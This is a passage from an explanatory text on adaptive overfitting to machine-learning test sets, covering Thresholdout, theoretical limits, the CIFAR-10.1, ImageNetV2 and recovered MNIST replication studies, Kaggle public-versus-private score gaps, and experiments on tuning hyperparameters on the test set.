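The amount of noise to add is a compromise between accurate scores and protection against overfitting. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe the two extremes. Exact scores describe the test set perfectly but carry no guarantee about fresh data. An organiser who answers "50%" to every submission makes overfitting impossible, but the scores then contain no information about the models.

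### Thresholdout, a reusable test set

Researchers often have an estimate of a model's accuracy before they turn to the test set, and only want to know whether it is right. Dwork and colleagues used this in their 2015 paper to design Thresholdout, an algorithm that stands between the researcher and the test set, which they call the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, the number of times the algorithm may report a holdout score. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
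2. The researcher, who can use the training set freely, submits a model. The algorithm calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.
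5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

A researcher whose training results mostly hold up on the holdout learns very little about it, so the permitted number of queries grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of models that overfit the training set stays somewhat below n².

Dwork and colleagues simulated repeated testing on artificial data in which there was nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. They kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than one standard deviation in each. Their classifier then predicted the label by a vote among up to 500 of the kept attributes, chosen for the strongest training correlations. With an ordinary holdout, it scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on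 fresh data.

The attributes correspond to the random lists in the majority-vote attack. About 5% of useless attributes pass the analyst's check by luck, which is roughly 500 out of 10,000. On the holdout, their correlations average 1.5 standard deviations in the chosen direction, and a calculation like the one for the majority vote gives an expected score of 63%. Yet the analyst was following a common procedure, picking variables that look promising and combining them. She probably saw checking each variable on the holdout as an extra precaution. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and checking data, would not have helped, because she would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the result.

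When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, overfitting to the holdout essentially disappeared. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be wrong by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly but truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues ran these experiments in settings well outside what their proof covers. For 1,000 queries, an error of at most 4 points and a 5% risk of failure, the published formula requires about 11 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. The experiment used 10,000. The algorithm is also less suited to large neural networks. Such a network can get nearly every training example right, so its training accuracy would almost always differ from its holdout accuracy, and a few dozen submissions could exhaust a small budget.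 The proof still holds if the organiser replaces training accuracy with any other estimate, so using a score on a separate validation set could avoid this problem.

### Limits on every method

Adding noise raises the safe number of queries from about n to about n². *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no method with a practical running time can stay accurate for more than about n³ queries against every possible questioner. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n², so the simple noise method is close to the best possible. Both results assume that some calculations are easy to do but hard to undo, as nearly all cryptography does.

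In both proofs, an attacker works out which examples are in the organiser's test set. She uses a technique invented for tracing pirated films, in which each customer's copy has different hidden marks, so an illegal copy reveals who supplied it. Here the test examples correspond to the customers who supplied the illegal copy, and each accurate answer reveals a little about which examples they are. The attacker encrypts her questions so that the organiser can read them only for examples in the test set. Once the attacker knows the test set, she asks about a property that none of its examples has but many others do, as *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) describes. An organiser who can judge only from the test set will answer wrongly.

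Methods with unlimited computing time can avoid this limit when the number of possible examples is not too large. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues includes one that handles a number of queries nearly exponential in n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible examples. For 32-by-32-pixel colour images, the size used in CIFAR-10, that number has more than 7,000 digits.

The noise must also be unpredictable to withstand a sufficiently powerful attacker. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues proved, with ChatGPT's help, that an attacker with unlimited computing power can defeat any method without randomness after about n queries, ignoring a logarithmic factor (*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, 2026). The attacker considers every test set that fits the answers so far, works out what the method would reply for each, and picks a question whose answer will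 rule out about half of them. Against real developers, who have limited computing power, a method without true randomness can still handle about n² queries by generating random-looking numbers from the test data.

For a benchmark with 10,000 test examples, n² is 100 million queries. Steinke and Ullman's attacker also knows the whole population the examples came from, which no researcher does. Their theorem therefore matters mainly to people who design leaderboards, because it means they shouldn't expect to find a practical method that is safe against everyone. For ordinary benchmarks, which report exact scores, the relevant limit is much lower, about n queries.

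### Researchers who are not attacking the test set

Researchers have tested more models (k) on CIFAR-10 than it has test images (n), so the worst-case formula √(k/n) allows an error of 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The theorem doesn't estimate how wrong the scores actually are.

The majority vote relies on the attacker keeping every score, because she learns as much from a list that did badly as from one that did well. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so nobody could combine them in this way.

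But simple hill climbing can also overfit. Suppose someone starts with a random list of 10,000 binary labels, changes one label per query and keeps the change only if the score rises. After 1,000 queries, she has corrected about 500 wrong labels and her score is 55%, without her keeping any record of the changes that failed. Researchers also keep a change if the score goes up, but they can't normally change one answer at a time. A new learning rate alters many predictions at once, on fresh images as well as test images, and it may raise the score because the model really is better. The theorems don't cover this possibility, because their attacker gains nothing from making a better model.

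Feldman and colleagues tested how far deliberate attacks could raise a score on the ImageNet test set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. They started from the predictions of a model with about 75% accuracy. Their most effective attack considered only the model's two highest-ranked labels for each image, which reduced the problem to two classes. With 5,000 queries, it raised the score by about 3 points, whereas the majority vote on coin-toss labels gains 10 points with the same ratio of queries to examples. They also proved that, with no prior knowledge of the labels, the number of queries needed for a given gain rises at least in proportion to the number of classes. They suspect that well-meaning researchers are unlikely to stumble on attacks this elaborate. A more effective attack may exist, however.

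Zrnic and Hardt tried to describe ordinary researchers mathematically. In one of their models, the influence of everything learned earlier shrinks by a factor λ at each step, as it might for someone who pays most attention to recent results. If λ stays below 1 by a fixed amount, a suitable way of answering queries keeps the error near a constant multiple of √(log k / n), the rate for models fixed in advance. Ignoring other constants, the multiplier is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 5 for λ = 0.9 and about 21 for λ = 0.99. The model doesn't cover a majority vote that gives every score equal weight.

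They did not measure λ for any real researcher. A single researcher may well forget what she tried last year, but the field loses such information more slowly, because each new design starts from published code and weights that people selected partly on earlier test scores.

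## New test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST

The worst-case theorems don't show how much researchers have actually overfitted to their test sets. One way to find out is to collect new images using the original procedure and score existing models on them. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), and again with more models and a second benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019).

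### Following the old recipes

CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Tiny Images still held plenty of pictures suitable for a new test set. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and listed the 25 most common nouns in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. Matching these nouns mattered because the classes are odder than their names suggest, and the most common noun in the airplane class, for instance, is "stealth bomber".

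The makers of CIFAR-10 had paid students to pick images and then reviewed the picks themselves. For the new set, CIFAR-10.1, one author picked the images and a second reviewed them. They sampled about 2,000 images with the same mix of nouns as CIFAR-10 and removed near-copies of its images. They ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues modelled their new test set on the validation set of 50,000 images, whose labels are public, unlike those of the official test images. Researchers both tune their models and report results on the validation set, so it has served as the field's test set. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the old validation images, for pictures uploaded shortly after the original collection ended in 2012. They took the results in order of upload date because Flickr's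 relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models classify easily.

The search produced 208,145 candidates, many of them useless. Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, as the makers of ImageNet had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old validation images, so Recht and colleagues could choose ten new pictures per class with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. Finally, they checked all 10,000 pictures by hand and replaced bad ones over 33 rounds. At one stage, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues. The finished set is called ImageNetV2.

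### Lower scores in nearly the same order

All 34 models tested on CIFAR-10.1 and all 67 tested on ImageNetV2 were less accurate than on the original test sets. The models ranged from methods that predate deep networks to the record holders of 2018. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, for neural networks, by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Fall in points |
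|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest model | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the ResNets are very deep networks by He and colleagues. A more lenient ImageNet score counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The best network fell from 96% to 90% on that score, which put it between the competition winners of 2013 and 2014. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress.

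The order of the models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 network stayed first, no CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places, and no ImageNet model moved more than five. Two straight lines describe most of the results, with accuracies in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 to 1.76. For ImageNet, the interval was 1.07 to 1.19 points.

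### What the slope says about overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Let D be the population of images behind the old test set, D′ the population behind the new one, and A(D) the accuracy a model would have on unlimited images from D. Then

A(old) − A(new) = [A(old) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(new)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the size of any adaptive overfitting. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder or otherwise different. The third is chance variation from sampling. With 10,000 images, sampling changes a score by at most one point in 95% of cases and by at most two points in 99.99%, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

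Comparing early and late models can help separate the first two gaps, which one model's scores can't do. Suppose the new images are exactly as hard as the old ones. An early model, built when few people had used the benchmark, scores 85% on the old test set and would get 84% on unlimited fresh images. A late model, built after years of tuning on the same test set, scores 95% but would get only 89% on fresh images. The field has gained ten points on the old test set and five on the new one, so the slope of new scores against old is 0.5. If further tuning improved only the fit to the old test images, the new scores would stop rising.

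Recht and colleagues found that later models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, although overfitting should have affected them most. They took this as evidence that the new images were harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop.

The argument is good against severe overfitting but weaker against mild overfitting, because harder images raise the slope even without overfitting. Suppose every model makes twice as many errors on the new images and none has overfitted. An early model then goes from 85% to 70% and a late one from 95% to 90%, a slope of 2. If one point of the late model's 95% came from overfitting, its accuracy on the new images would be 88%, and the slope would still be 1.8. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting would not show up in the slope if it had lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

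The answer even depends on how one measures the loss. In percentage points the best CIFAR-10 network lost least, but its errors multiplied by 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the weakest model. Recht and colleagues suggest a scale that allows for this. They imagine that each image has a difficulty and each model a skill, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed in both test sets, then

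Φ⁻¹(new) = u · Φ⁻¹(old) + v

for some constants u and v. The transformation Φ⁻¹ stretches differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On ImageNet this line fits the full range of models better than the plain one.

On this scale, the published accuracies give a slope of about 1.04 between the weakest and best CIFAR-10 models, and about 0.94 between AlexNet and the best ImageNet network. Most of the 1.7 therefore comes from the new images being harder. The 0.94 could mean that the new ImageNet images vary more in difficulty than the originals, or that later networks had overfitted slightly. The shortfall is small, since with a slope of 1 the best network would have scored about 74% on the new images instead of 72.2%.

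A less famous check in the same paper seems more convincing if these choices of scale are a concern. Recht and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts. For each part, they trained networks on the other four parts plus the official test images, then tested them on the part left out. If researchers had picked designs that happened to suit the 10,000 official test images, those designs should do worse on other images from the same collection. But a network that scored 93.6% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five substitutes, and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two other CIFAR-10 networks and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Researchers also choose designs that fit the training images quickly and well, so the substitutes were not completely independent of design choices.

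### Why the new images were harder

The new CIFAR-10 test images did not look obviously harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the two sets apart, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for models, and on average did no worse on the new ones. Retuning a network's hyperparameters for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

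Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet scores changed a great deal with selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked a picture. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using pictures that more workers had ticked. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
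|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers ticked each one | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most-ticked images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which pictures they chose. This was about the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few small networks with similar accuracy. It made the results harder to explain, because the matched set had the right selection frequency and still produced the largest fall in accuracy.

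*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching of new pictures to old ones was flawed. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of workers in general who would tick a picture. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor, so if one gets eight votes out of ten, that score is probably too high. ImageNet pictures have already survived an earlier round of voting, so the same score is more likely to be accurate for them. Matching pictures by score therefore pairs ImageNet pictures with worse new ones.

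They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times and keeping the fair coins that land heads every time. The two groups are identical on those flips, and only further flips would show the difference. Recht and colleagues had similarly checked their match with the same votes they had used to choose the pictures. This is the same kind of data reuse that their study was looking for in the selection of models.

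In a simple version of the theory, when each picture gets n votes, a share n/(n + c) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool. The constant c depends on how picture quality varies in the pool. With c = 4, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the share resembling the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten votes per picture and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues collected about forty new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, whereas in the original votes the new images had a slightly higher average. Reweighting the images by the new votes cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for noise in the new votes reduced it further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. They also found the effect in the original voting data, where matching with five votes per image instead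 of ten increased the fall from 12 points to 14.

The correction also lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 in their calculation to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, which makes it much less reassuring. One would expect a slope of roughly 1 if the two sets were equally hard and nobody had overfitted, but the margin also allows for a slope of 0.92, and so for slightly diminishing returns. Engstrom and colleagues cannot say how much of the remaining 3.6 points is overfitting and how much is distribution shift. They suspect that further flaws in the voting, such as workers who tick nearly everything, explain some of it. Overfitting on ImageNet could therefore account for a few points at most, unless some remaining difference made the new pictures easier and so masked more. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, which two people assembled without any votes.

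The way people choose pictures can have an even larger effect. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt built LAIONet, a counterpart to ImageNet drawn from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. ImageNet models did significantly worse on it. Shirali and Hardt chose pictures by caption alone, whereas the ImageNet workers looked at the pictures, and people who look tend to keep typical, simple ones. A model's accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends partly on this preference.

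### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues had recommended that makers of future benchmarks hide a second test set for several years, which would avoid such disputes. The contest site Kaggle hides one during each competition. MNIST had a second test set by accident. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 had since disappeared.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recreated the MNIST digits from the government's original scans. They worked from some very old code and two paragraphs describing the procedure, one of which gave the wrong number of digits. They adjusted their version until it reproduced the known training images almost pixel for pixel. It was close enough to use for testing, since a small network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official 10,000 test digits and 0.81% on the recreated versions.

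The recovered digits were a little harder for every method (all figures are error rates):

| Method | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, a 1990s network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

After about 25 years of use, the official scores overstated accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most. The ranking was almost unchanged, which Yadav and Bottou attribute to researchers comparing classifiers on the same digits. From nearest neighbours to the best combination, accuracy rises by 2.71 points on the official digits and 2.87 on the recovered ones, so these results show no sign of diminishing returns either. For nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, the settings that worked best on the official test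 set also worked best on the recovered digits.

Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is much milder than people feared. The small difference in error rates is better treated as an upper bound on the rot than as an estimate of it, because part of the difference may have other causes. All the classifiers were tested on the same 10,000 official digits, so if those digits were slightly easy by chance, every classifier would score slightly too well. The official digits are also not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000, because 4,999 of them come from only 48 Census employees.

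### Training the same designs on different data

The studies above kept the trained models fixed and changed the test images only slightly. In the notation of the two-level search, they tested the weights w, which a network had learned from the old training images. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead tested the designs a, by training the main ImageNet architectures again on deliberately different data.

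Salaudeen and Hardt report the unchanged ranking of architectures that Hardt cites in defence of benchmarks. They also report that each architecture improved on earlier ones by nearly the same amount on both datasets, and that the ranking held when training started from pretrained weights.

If the field is viewed as a search process, this result matters more than the slopes because it concerns the designs that researchers kept. Since the comparison covers milestones from different years, it is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, whose order changes more easily. But on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST also, rankings and relative gains held on the new data, although the accuracy figures did not.

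This regularity, in which models that do better on the original test also do better on a shifted one, is known as "accuracy on the line", after *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it often appears because the shifted test sets leave out harmful changes.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example of such a change. If most training photographs of cows include grass and most photographs of camels include sand, a model can use the background as a shortcut. Suppose one model does this and scores 95% on ordinary photographs but 60% on photographs of cows on beaches, while another has learned the animals' shapes and scores 92% and 85% (the figures are invented). Anyone who chooses by the score on ordinary photographs will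 pick the model that does worse on beaches. New photographs collected in the same way as the originals would not expose the mistake, because nearly all of those cows would be standing on grass too.

A single average can also hide such cases when they are already in the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched several widely used shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern fails. They found groups where scores on the original and shifted tests were unrelated, or where models that did better on the original test did worse on the shifted one. A program that searches for exceptions will tend to find some, so it matters that the examples in each group have something recognisable in common. The finding doesn't contradict Recht and colleagues, who kept the new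 images as close to the old as they could. But it limits how widely their result applies, since a model ranking that holds under a mild change of data may reverse under a change that breaks a shortcut the models use.

The researchers in all of these studies also had the advantage of knowing what the models had trained on. About 800 of the 10,000 official CIFAR-10 test images are near-copies of training images, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of them right. A classifier that scores 93% on the whole test set scores about 92.4% without these images, so they explain little of an eight-point fall. Recht and colleagues could calculate this, and keep such copies out of CIFAR-10.1, only because everyone had trained on the same 50,000 published images.

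## Public and final scores on Kaggle, and tuning on the test set on purpose

Kaggle usually splits a contest's test data at random into two sets before anyone submits a model. With a split like this, distribution shift can't explain a difference between scores on the two sets.

Kaggle splits a contest's test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants receive all the test examples without labels, aren't told which part each example belongs to, and submit predictions for all of them. The server scores the two parts separately. It shows the public score on a running leaderboard during the contest and, at the end, reveals the private score, which determines the winner.

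In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues subtracted the private score from the public score for each submission to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants had no feedback from the private part of the test set, so the private score is a fair estimate of how a model does on fresh data. If the test set was split at random, any consistent excess in the public scores is adaptive overfitting.

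### Thousands of submissions, small gaps

The four largest contests scored by plain accuracy were:

| Contest | Submissions | Public test examples | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
| Predicting insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| Recognising speech | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Classifying product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

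In all four contests, private scores rose with the public ones instead of stalling, and the two stayed nearly equal.

Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two contests the public and private scores still matched closely. In the other two they differed by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. In the insurance contest the public scores were higher, as overfitting would produce. Accuracy there was around 55%, and with test sets of the size used in that contest, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. In the speech contest the private scores were higher, even though there were nearly eight submissions for every public test example, enough for the worst-case bounds to allow any error.

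A stricter test did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test examples would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four contests. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which nobody could have adapted to the leaderboard. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many contestants use the same standard software, so one unlucky division can affect hundreds of similar models. Picking the top 10% by public score also favours lucky submissions. Roelofs and colleagues accept that mild overfitting may have occurred.

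They also averaged the gap over all submissions in each of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 29 of them, the average was within about two points of zero, with positive and negative values roughly balanced. The other 86 contests used different measures, and they could not compute error bars for these from Kaggle's records, but the scores looked similar. Blum and Hardt had earlier seen the same thing in one contest on judging photographs, where the top 50 of 1,785 submissions did slightly worse on the public part than on the private one.

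A small gap between public and private scores can still matter if the leaders are close together. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared the winner's lead over the submission at the top-10% mark with the typical noise between public and private scores in eight Kaggle contests. The lead was smaller than the noise in five of them. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores were lower on the private images than on the public ones by more than the winner's lead. They attribute the drop to overfitting, although a difference between the two sets of images could also have caused it.

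### Contests where the two scores disagreed

Roelofs and colleagues found large average gaps between public and final scores in five of the 34 accuracy contests. The organisers of one, on robots detecting surfaces, confirmed that the public and private examples were not random samples of the same data. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its test set was effectively much smaller than it looked. A third had 90 public test examples. The last two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples. On 100 examples, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard deviation of four percentage points.

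Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for the contest with the faulty division and for those with tiny private sets. It is less convincing for the contest with 90 public examples, since overfitting should be easiest on a small public set. Excluding such cases limits the reassuring result to large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 examples.

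Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, describe a contest they ran on Kaggle's classroom platform to predict from scans whether a throat tumour was linked to a virus. The test set had only 165 patients, divided about equally between the public and private parts, and roughly 12 patients in each part had tumours without the virus. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The team that came first on the public leaderboard, with a perfect 1.0, came last on the private one, with 0.52.

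The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles, took a similar risk with a benchmark meant to last. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the danger of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

Distribution shift returns in contests that split their data by date. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes one in which contestants forecast Walmart's sales. Many leading teams found that multiplying their forecasts by between 1.02 and 1.05 improved the public score, and they expected sales to keep rising in June, as in earlier years. The trend did not continue in June 2016, so the adjustment they had tuned to the public score hurt their final results. Some of the top 100 teams fell sharply, while teams that had not used the multiplier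 rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

Bönisch and Losaria also report that public and private scores on Kaggle typically differ by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure doesn't contradict the smaller ones from Roelofs and colleagues, because it includes contests that split their data by date and ignores the direction of each difference, so chance and changes over time count as much as overfitting does.

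### Incentives to climb and to be careful

Kaggle contestants have strong reasons to climb the leaderboard, since the best win medals and often money. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) recounts how one contestant set up a program to submit slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed. A lucky entry put him at the top of the public leaderboard, but he came seventh on the private one.

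Kaggle prizes depend on the private score, so contestants have a reason not to trust the public one. When Bönisch and Losaria sorted the forum discussions of 418 contests by topic, the most common topic included cross-validation and the two leaderboards. The Kaggle results therefore come from people who know they will be scored on hidden data. A researcher working on CIFAR-10 faces no such test, because she can publish the score she sees while developing her model.

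### Breaking the rule 1,200 times

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when researchers ignore the textbook rule altogether. They used CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of one-dimensional signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE. In MRPC, a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. In RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each benchmark they took eight architectures and carried out 30 runs with each, as follows:

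1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of examples, and divide the unused examples into a validation half and a test half.
2. Choose 30 random configurations of hyperparameters, including the random seed that sets the starting weights, and train one model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score, and separately the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the two models' test scores.

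That makes 1,200 runs and 36,000 trained models. The gap in each run is

Δ = (test score of the model picked on the test half) − (test score of the model picked on the validation half)

Δ can't be negative, because the model picked on the test half has the highest test score of the 30. The two halves are the same size and equally random, so neither way of choosing should find better models on average. The mean of Δ therefore measures how much tuning on the test set inflates a score. Fregonara and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10.1, the replacement test set by Recht and colleagues. Models picked on the validation half averaged 86.16% there and models picked on the test half averaged 86.12%, so picking on the test half no longer gave an advantage.

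| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean gap in points | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.1 | 48% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.6 | 20% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.3 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 1.1 | 41% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.8 | 26% |

The inflation was smallest on the benchmark with by far the most test examples, which is consistent with the Kaggle results. In nearly all the runs without a gap, the same configuration scored highest on both halves. When Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on the test examples, scores reached 99% to 100%. Choosing among 30 configurations raised scores by less than a tenth as much.

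Their statistical test makes the effect sound more dramatic. They count how often tuning on the test half wins, with a tie as half a win, and call overfitting significant if the rate is reliably above 50%. It became significant with only about three configurations on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, and with about 13 on CIFAR-10. But tuning on the test half can never lose, so the rate cannot fall below 50%, and four wins and 26 ties in 30 runs are enough for significance. A significant result therefore means little more than that the two halves sometimes favour different models.

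The gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation for 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark across MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC. All four exceptions were on MRPC. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the harm is mild. However, run-to-run noise moves a score in either direction and averages out over many runs, while tuning on the test set only raises it, so a bias smaller than the noise can still decide a close comparison.

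When every architecture was tuned on the test half, the rankings hardly changed. They were identical on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, and on MRPC and CoLA one pair of adjacent architectures with nearly equal scores swapped places. The best architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. These rankings use averages over 30 runs, though, and a single-run comparison would be less stable under either tuning method.

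The experiment also covers only one short search at a time. When Fregonara and colleagues tried 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples with one MNIST-1D network, 16 of 30 runs had no gap, about as many as before. But they chose configurations at random, and a developer who learns from each score could overfit more. They also didn't test how much overfitting builds up when many groups reuse one test set for years. The Kaggle contests, with up to 35,000 submissions each, are closer to that situation.

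### Whether to accept tuning on the test set

Gencoglu and colleagues could only infer from incentives that researchers commonly tune on the test set, but Fregonara and colleagues found the practice in well-known code. Because the official test labels for ImageNet and GLUE are secret, researchers often both tune and report results on the validation set. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, checks the validation score after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model. The code for the influential image models DeiT, BEiT and MAE even labels the validation set "test" in its output. Facebook researchers kept the version of their language model RoBERTa that had the highest validation score on GLUE tasks, and reported that score.

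These examples don't show how common the practice is. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gives better evidence for one subfield, metric learning, which trains models to place similar images close together. Most papers in the subfield used no validation set. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the methods properly and compared them on equal terms, methods from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well, although researchers had often claimed to double the accuracy of the older ones. Tuning on the test set was not the only cause of the exaggerated gains, because many of those papers also used better networks for the new methods or copied poor results for the old ones.

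Fregonara and colleagues recommend that researchers treat tuning on the test set as normal and say openly when they do it. Their rankings support this if everyone tunes in the same way and tries about the same number of configurations. They acknowledge that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one tuned on a validation set, and their published averages show how much that can matter. Suppose that only the second-best architecture on each benchmark is tuned on the test set:

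| Benchmark | Leader, tuned on validation set | Runner-up, tuned on test set | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 94.79% | Leader |
| CoLA | 86.22% | 85.54% | Leader |
| MNIST-1D | 64.59% | 64.96% | Runner-up |
| MRPC | 86.23% | 87.13% | Runner-up |
| RTE | 73.62% | 74.65% | Runner-up |

The wrong architecture wins on three of the five benchmarks. Of the 35 pairs of neighbours in the five rankings, 18 switch order when only the lower-ranked one is tuned on the test set, and two switch when both are.

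If researchers disclosed that they had tuned on the test set, readers would at least know that a comparison was unequal. To correct for it, readers would also need to know how many configurations each side had tried, and even then they could only guess how many points to subtract. Researchers who tune on a validation set must set aside labelled data, but they avoid this problem and, judging by the CIFAR-10.1 check, get equally good models.

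## Why repeated testing did less damage than theory allowed

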